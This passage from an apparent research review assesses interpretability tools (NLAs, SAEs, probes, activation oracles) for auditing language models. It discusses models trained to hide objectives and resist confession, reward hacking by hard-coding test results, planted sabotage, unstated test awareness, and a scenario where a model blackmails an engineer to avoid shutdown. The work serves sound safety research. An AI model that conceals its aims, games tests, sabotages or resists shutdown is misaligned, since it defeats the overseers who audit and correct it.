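In the artificial settings, this worked almost perfectly. New NLAs trained on the altered models stated nearly all the chosen facts correctly, the private codes disappeared, and the language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats. On Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text, probes benefited more than NLAs. New probes could detect the chosen words reliably, but only 44% of the words a new NLA named were in the text, compared with 6% for an ordinary model. Keeping 64 words readable raised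 the loss by about 0.010 nats, which was indistinguishable from zero, while keeping 512 readable raised it by 0.14 to 0.20.

Dingeto therefore suggests using the NLA to propose claims and a probe to check them. In one test, an adversary replaced a true word in an explanation with a false one, choosing the replacement that lowered the reconstruction score least. This removed about 87% of the usual penalty for a false word. A probe on the altered model still ranked true words above false ones with probability 0.952, compared with 0.508 on an ordinary model (guessing would give 0.5).

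The protection covers only the words chosen in advance. For other words, the probe did no better on the altered model than on the ordinary one (0.66 against 0.70). Further training erodes the effect within a few hundred steps unless the developer keeps the classifiers running. A fact that a probe can read may also not affect the model's behaviour. When Dingeto patched the activations that held the chosen facts, the behaviour hardly changed.

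### Claims about the model's computation

All the fact checks above compare claims with the text the model was reading. But a safety auditor is usually more interested in what the model is doing with that text, such as planning an answer or hiding a motive. Lek and colleagues' judge left out claims about hidden computation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their figures don't cover such claims either.

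Checking an explanation against the text is an unreliable way to tell whether it describes the model's computation accurately. A perfect summary of a passage may reveal nothing about how the model uses it. If the model has misread the passage, a correct explanation of its activation would contain a false claim about the passage, and a fact check would count that claim as an error.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one claim about computation by intervening. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's text repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, suggesting that the model had already planned its rhyme. In this text, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They then rebuilt an activation from each version and added the scaled difference between the two to the model's activation at the line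 break. About half the time, the model then ended the next line with "mouse" or "house". Some of the other completions were incoherent.

The result supports the claim that the state at the line break influences the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the model had planned "rabbit", since, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, a direction built from a text full of mice might promote the word "mouse" whatever the plan was. The result is also not evidence for the rest of the explanation, which included invented lines of verse.

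Their second experiment avoided naming the answer. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, and adding the resulting direction made odd answers more common than adding a random direction did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, that the added direction acts like a new instruction saying even numbers are penalised. On that reading, the state affects the choice, but the experiment doesn't show that it is a belief. The behaviour was also fragile and did not seem to recur in the public version of the model.

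A similar dispute concerns whether NLAs can detect a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations mentioned testing more often in safety tests than in ordinary use, and tended to mention it less when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same pattern would appear if the activation only recorded how artificial the prompt looked.

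### Predicting what a change would do

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked whether such explanations help predict a model's behaviour. Their method, CHIVE, searches a model's responses to realistic prompts for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a short program and, in 26 of 30 responses, gave the wrong range for a function that produces random numbers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

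In each test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it had moved its frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was at most 15. Claude could also consult an NLA, an SAE or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. Claude's predictions were no better with any of these tools than from reading the conversation alone. The result was similar for a second target model, with predictors from two other companies, and after an automated overnight search for better prompts and settings.

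Claude used the tools' outputs, which sometimes supplied a missing fact but misled it or left out the relevant information often enough to cancel the benefit. The outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it produced, but rarely connected the two. The NLA's text explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

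This is compatible with Lek and colleagues' finding that explanations are useful. Their judge couldn't see the passage, so even a rough summary helped it, but Claude already had the whole conversation, so a summary added nothing. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites Anurin (2026), who concluded that much of the reconstruction quality of released NLAs comes from common-sense summaries of the prompt.

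Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their test is only a proxy. Anyone who can run the model can try the edit and doesn't need a tool to predict the outcome. NLAs would be most valuable for questions that no edit can answer, such as whether a model behaved as it did because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Some outcomes may also be impossible to predict without running the experiment. But if a tool doesn't help when researchers can check the answer, they don't yet have good reason to trust it on questions they can't check.

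Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs mainly for suggesting hypotheses, which other methods then test. For example, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the NLA's text suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated but the replies were still in the original foreign language. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four of the published case studies, including this one, and found that Claude could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour. This weakens the case that the NLA was needed, although a researcher relying on guesses would still have to decide which of several possible causes to pursue.

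The same kinds of tools have more clearly helped auditors when a model was deliberately trained to hide something. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves concepts in the activations that appear nowhere in the prompt, so they stand out. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually already in the prompt, and the auditor has to find out which part mattered.

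## What audits of language models have shown

An auditor of a language model looks for behaviour that the developers did not intend, such as flattering users or sabotaging their work. Researchers have tried interpretability tools in two kinds of audit. In the first, they train a hidden behaviour into a model (a model organism) and count how often auditors find it. In the second, a developer audits a real model before releasing it. Nobody knows which unintended behaviours a real model has, so if an auditor finds none, the model may be safe or the tool may have missed them.

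### A game with a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game with a model whose hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. Reward models grade a language model's responses during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later audited a model of this kind and described its training. The first stage included documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but one was an aversion to recommending a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

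Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) adds that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without this access failed.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *The Model Organism Lottery* that teams also used SAEs, identifying the objective by inspecting active latents. But a later experiment with AI agents in place of the human teams suggests that the SAEs depended on the training data too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the documents about the invented study. The first SAE may have been little more than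 a complicated way to search the training data. It would help less if the behaviour came from very rare documents, or from a conclusion the model had reached by combining many documents.

### Text explanations in the same game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested whether an agent could find the objective with an NLA. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that did not mention the invented study. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it did not know about the original game. The auditor won if its report established that the model knew its odd habits as documented biases of reward models.

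Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the response, and found text describing this as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder showed latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

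This is a real advantage over the SAE, but three features of the experiment make it hard to apply to an unknown model.

- The researchers placed the NLA just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a latent for reward-model bias. NLAs two-thirds of the way through, the position used for the team's main tests on ordinary Claude models, never mentioned reward models, although they did mention specific biases. An auditor who didn't already know the answer could easily have picked the wrong layer.
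- The NLA began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights had already absorbed the invented study. The same would be true in a real audit, but it means the text may come partly from the NLA's own knowledge and not from the activation.
- The researchers changed an earlier grading rule so that it gave credit for evidence from inside the model. They had good reason, since the old rule undervalued such reports, but the win rate depends on this choice.

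Surprisingly, agents that could search only the first-stage data did better than agents that could search all of it. The agents with only first-stage data soon searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents. Agents with all the data assumed that the problem came from later training and mostly searched there. The NLA helped these agents but not those with only the first-stage data. It also did not significantly increase the number of individual habits that agents found.

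### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Testing tools on one model can't establish which ones work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours included deferring to users who are wrong, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers planted each one in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained each version not to confess, once with a weaker method and once with a stronger one, which gave 56 models.

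The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model at length and then submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. Each success rate averages 16 runs per model.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue, without chat formatting | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
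| Many replies whose opening words are already written | 51.6% |
| Conversations from an automated safety test | 30.9% |
| Activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. With each tool, a second language model writes a varied set of prompts and the agent reads the results. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

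Tools that read or alter activations helped only on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker method against confessing, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with the stronger method. The hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger method, had an average success rate of 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat there by more than 2.1 points.

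Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave little benefit overall, but they helped in the case of a model that was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE's latents pointed to AI governance, so the agent asked about it. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with the prewritten openings.

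In other cases, the agent had the evidence and still failed. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE showed a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty caused a different problem, because it often made models admit to misbehaviour they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. A tool can therefore do well when researchers test its output directly and still not help an auditor.

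Every model in this benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not measure how often an agent would wrongly report one in a normal model. The agent also had ten guesses per run, which makes success easier than for an auditor who has to commit to one conclusion.

### Equally strong behaviours that are harder to find

The groups in AuditBench might differ because some training methods produce stronger behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues removed most of this difference in strength. They trained small models, with about a billion parameters, to believe false facts about baking cakes, to prefer Italian food or to bring up submarines in military discussions. For each behaviour they used seven training methods and adjusted the training until the models showed it about equally often when the subject came up. Nearly all the rates were within 6 percentage points of the rate for a reference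 model with the same behaviour.

They then tested four tools that read or alter activations. They ran the activation oracles on prompts unrelated to the behaviour, and a language model that had not been told what the behaviour was had to infer it from the oracles' answers. The oracles were also given the original model's activations for comparison, which makes the task easier.

| How the model acquired the behaviour | Correct with an activation oracle |
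|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, with the behaviour built into the original training data | 10.8% |
| Imitation of another trained model, average | 16.3% |
| Imitation of a model trained on pairs of better and worse replies | 5.6% |

The second row comes closest to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice, because Szablewski and colleagues altered some of the data in one stage of the model's original training. Most researchers instead add a separate round of training afterwards. The models in the last two rows learned from the replies of another model that already had the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that these models are harder to read because the replies lack the unnatural style of most data written to plant a behaviour.

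The ranking of the training methods was mostly inconsistent, changing with the behaviour, the tool and sometimes the base model. Diluting the data with unrelated text clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in the other four, although researchers had expected dilution to make a behaviour harder to find. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, at least for the cake facts, so chance differences between training runs probably don't explain the results.

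A success rate on planted behaviours therefore depends on both the tool and how the models were trained. Auditors can't apply it to a real model because nobody knows which planted models the real one resembles. If natural behaviours are more like those in the second row, most published rates overestimate how well the tools would work on real models. The evidence for this is limited because the models were small and the behaviours harmless. However, Karvonen and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models. They chose their three tools because each had helped in earlier audits of specially trained models, but none helped predict what caused ordinary behaviour.

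### Testing the whole audit

Developers can also test a complete audit procedure by planting a behaviour in a model and checking whether the audit finds it. For its assessment of Claude 4, Anthropic built an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations at once. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that this agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person working with an automated auditing agent audit five models. The auditors identified all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag the two benign ones.

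Treutlein and colleagues conclude that their audit would catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company. They did not train the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result does not extend to a model that conceals its aims. The audit also succeeded only three times out of three, which is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37% at the usual 95% level.

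### Leads in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to investigate several oddities it had already noticed. One was the model's habit, described earlier, of answering English prompts in other languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the NLA's explanations mentioned each language. In all five, the explanations mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model began to use it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, the user had mentioned vodka, but "Russian" appeared in the explanations before that point, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

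The team suspected the faulty training examples described earlier because the signs appeared so early. Finding those examples was good confirmation, since they exist whether or not the NLA is accurate. Retraining the model without them would test more directly whether they caused the behaviour.

In another investigation, the user asked the model to calculate a sum with a program that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on it. A separate method, which uses gradients to estimate how SAE latents affect the output, supported this explanation. It found that latents for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the question, and that they outweighed the latents for the program's result.

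The NLA's text also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. Karvonen and colleagues raise the same issue about published audits. Auditors often read the activations after the model has acted, and a representation of past deception may be very different from an intention to deceive.

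The researchers also point out that a claim about what a model believed often implies a claim about causes. Suppose an auditor reports that a model got around a restriction because it thought this was allowed. That is reassuring only if the model would have respected the restriction had it thought otherwise, and in the researchers' tests the tools did not help predict this kind of behavior. The researchers recommend treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive until someone has changed the prompt or the activations and observed the result. Most published case studies also lack a comparison with an auditor who only read the conversation, so it is hard to tell how much the tool added.

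### Measuring suspicions that a model does not state

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. It sometimes states this suspicion, but it may also suspect a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the NLA to look for unstated suspicion in Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each conversation, generated an explanation for each, and had a language model judge whether the explanation showed awareness of being tested. They flagged the conversation if any of the 50 did. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 explanations they graded by hand.

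They flagged 16% of conversations in a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned a test there. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, they flagged 26%. They flagged less than 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude's website and 2 of 50 internal coding sessions (4%), both about designing tests. The 4% rate served as an approximate level of background noise. The flagging rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of these 10 the model never said it suspected a test.

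If each of the 50 explanations in a conversation had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 4.9% of conversations would be flagged by mistake. The comparison with ordinary use therefore matters more than any single percentage. The background rate is also uncertain, since 2 out of 50 coding sessions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measurement changed when the belief should have changed. The comparison between tests and ordinary use was one such check. They also made two kinds of change:

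- **Steering.** They added or subtracted a direction obtained by comparing a prompt that says the model is being tested with a similar prompt that does not. On all six evaluations they tried, adding it raised the rate of flagged conversations and subtracting it lowered the rate.
- **Realism.** They had Claude rewrite test questions to look like requests from real users. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Across eleven evaluations, the rate fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

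The steering result is weaker support than it seems, because the researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. An NLA that can detect the concept of a test would then mention tests more often, whether or not the model believed it was being tested. The realism edits avoid this problem, but they also make the prompt look less artificial, which is the alternative explanation Šekrst and Geld proposed.

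One evaluation had something closer to a known answer, and the NLA did badly on it. The model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and it sometimes wrote that the scenario looked like a test. The NLA flagged fewer of these conversations than the model's own words did. One reason is that the sample covered only 50 tokens of a response with several thousand. If a suspicion took up 20 tokens out of 4,000, the sample would include at least one of them only 22% of the time. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked at tokens right next to the written suspicion, and the explanations there did not mention it either.

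They conclude that the measurement can be used to compare evaluations, but not to determine how strongly the model believes it is being tested. Reading every token would reduce the sampling problem, but the NLA generates roughly 500 tokens for each activation, so this is impractical for conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Whether two analysts would report the same thing

When no one knows the right answer, an auditor can at least ask whether another competent analyst would reach the same conclusion. This also matters for regulation, because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document each system's general logic, and a circuit might seem a natural source for that description.

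*Explanation Multiplicity* tested how analysts' choices affect the circuits found for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. These choices included the search method, the replacement for signals outside the circuit, the evaluation metric and the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement for the documentation, giving the circuit's most important layers and its size. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement, and the rest found no circuit that met the threshold.

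Two randomly chosen analyses produced different statements 73.2% of the time. Many of these differences were contradictions, since 47.9% of the analyses attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers and 43.6% to late ones.

| What the two analyses have in common | Chance that their statements differ |
|---|---|
| Model and task only | 73.2% |
| Also the evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with statements that mention only the layers | 27.1% |

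Random circuits would have disagreed 38.2% of the time under the conditions in the last row, so the circuits contain some information. But more than a quarter of pairs still disagreed about where in the model the behaviour arises.

The study proposes a rule for official documents. The analyst lists all the defensible choices, runs the analysis with each combination, and files the most common statement only if it accounts for a large enough share of the results. Here the most common statement accounted for 41.1% of the results, well below 80%, the most lenient threshold.

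Miller and colleagues argued that the replacement values partly define the task, so some of this disagreement may come from analyses of different questions. That would not help someone who reads only the filed statement. The overall figure also depends on which options the study included and which of them produced circuits, and it comes from one small model and one task. As with certified circuits, agreement would not prove a statement true.

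### Leads and proof of absence

A tool that is often wrong can still suggest useful leads. The language-switching investigation needed only one good lead, which the training data then confirmed. Wrong leads waste time, as the false confessions in AuditBench did, but an auditor who checks each lead will usually discard the wrong ones.

How strongly an audit supports the claim that a model has no hidden objective depends on how often the audit would have found one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the audit never raises a false alarm. The table shows how much a clean result should lower that estimate.

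| Detection rate | Chance of a hidden objective after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 15% (NLA agents without training data, at best) | 8.6% |
| 22.2% (average for the hardest group in AuditBench) | 8.0% |
| 58% (best tool in AuditBench) | 4.5% |
| 95% (hypothetical) | 0.6% |

A 15% win rate was a clear improvement over less than 3%, but finding nothing with a tool that succeeds so rarely hardly changes the estimate. The calculation also assumes that the rate from planted models applies to the real one, and the results of Szablewski and colleagues give reason to doubt this.

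Repeating an audit with the same tool may not help much, because the runs tend to miss the same things. If sixteen runs were independent and each had a 15% chance of success, all of them would fail only about 7% of the time. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this with ordinary chat, and none of the tools that use activations helped. When the model had to write the user's messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

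Prompting beat the tools that use activations in that case, but auditors may come to need those tools more. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain models fully to research that should help safety work within about 18 months. One reason is the worry that models' outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In Lindsey's view, this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and use tools that inspect activations.
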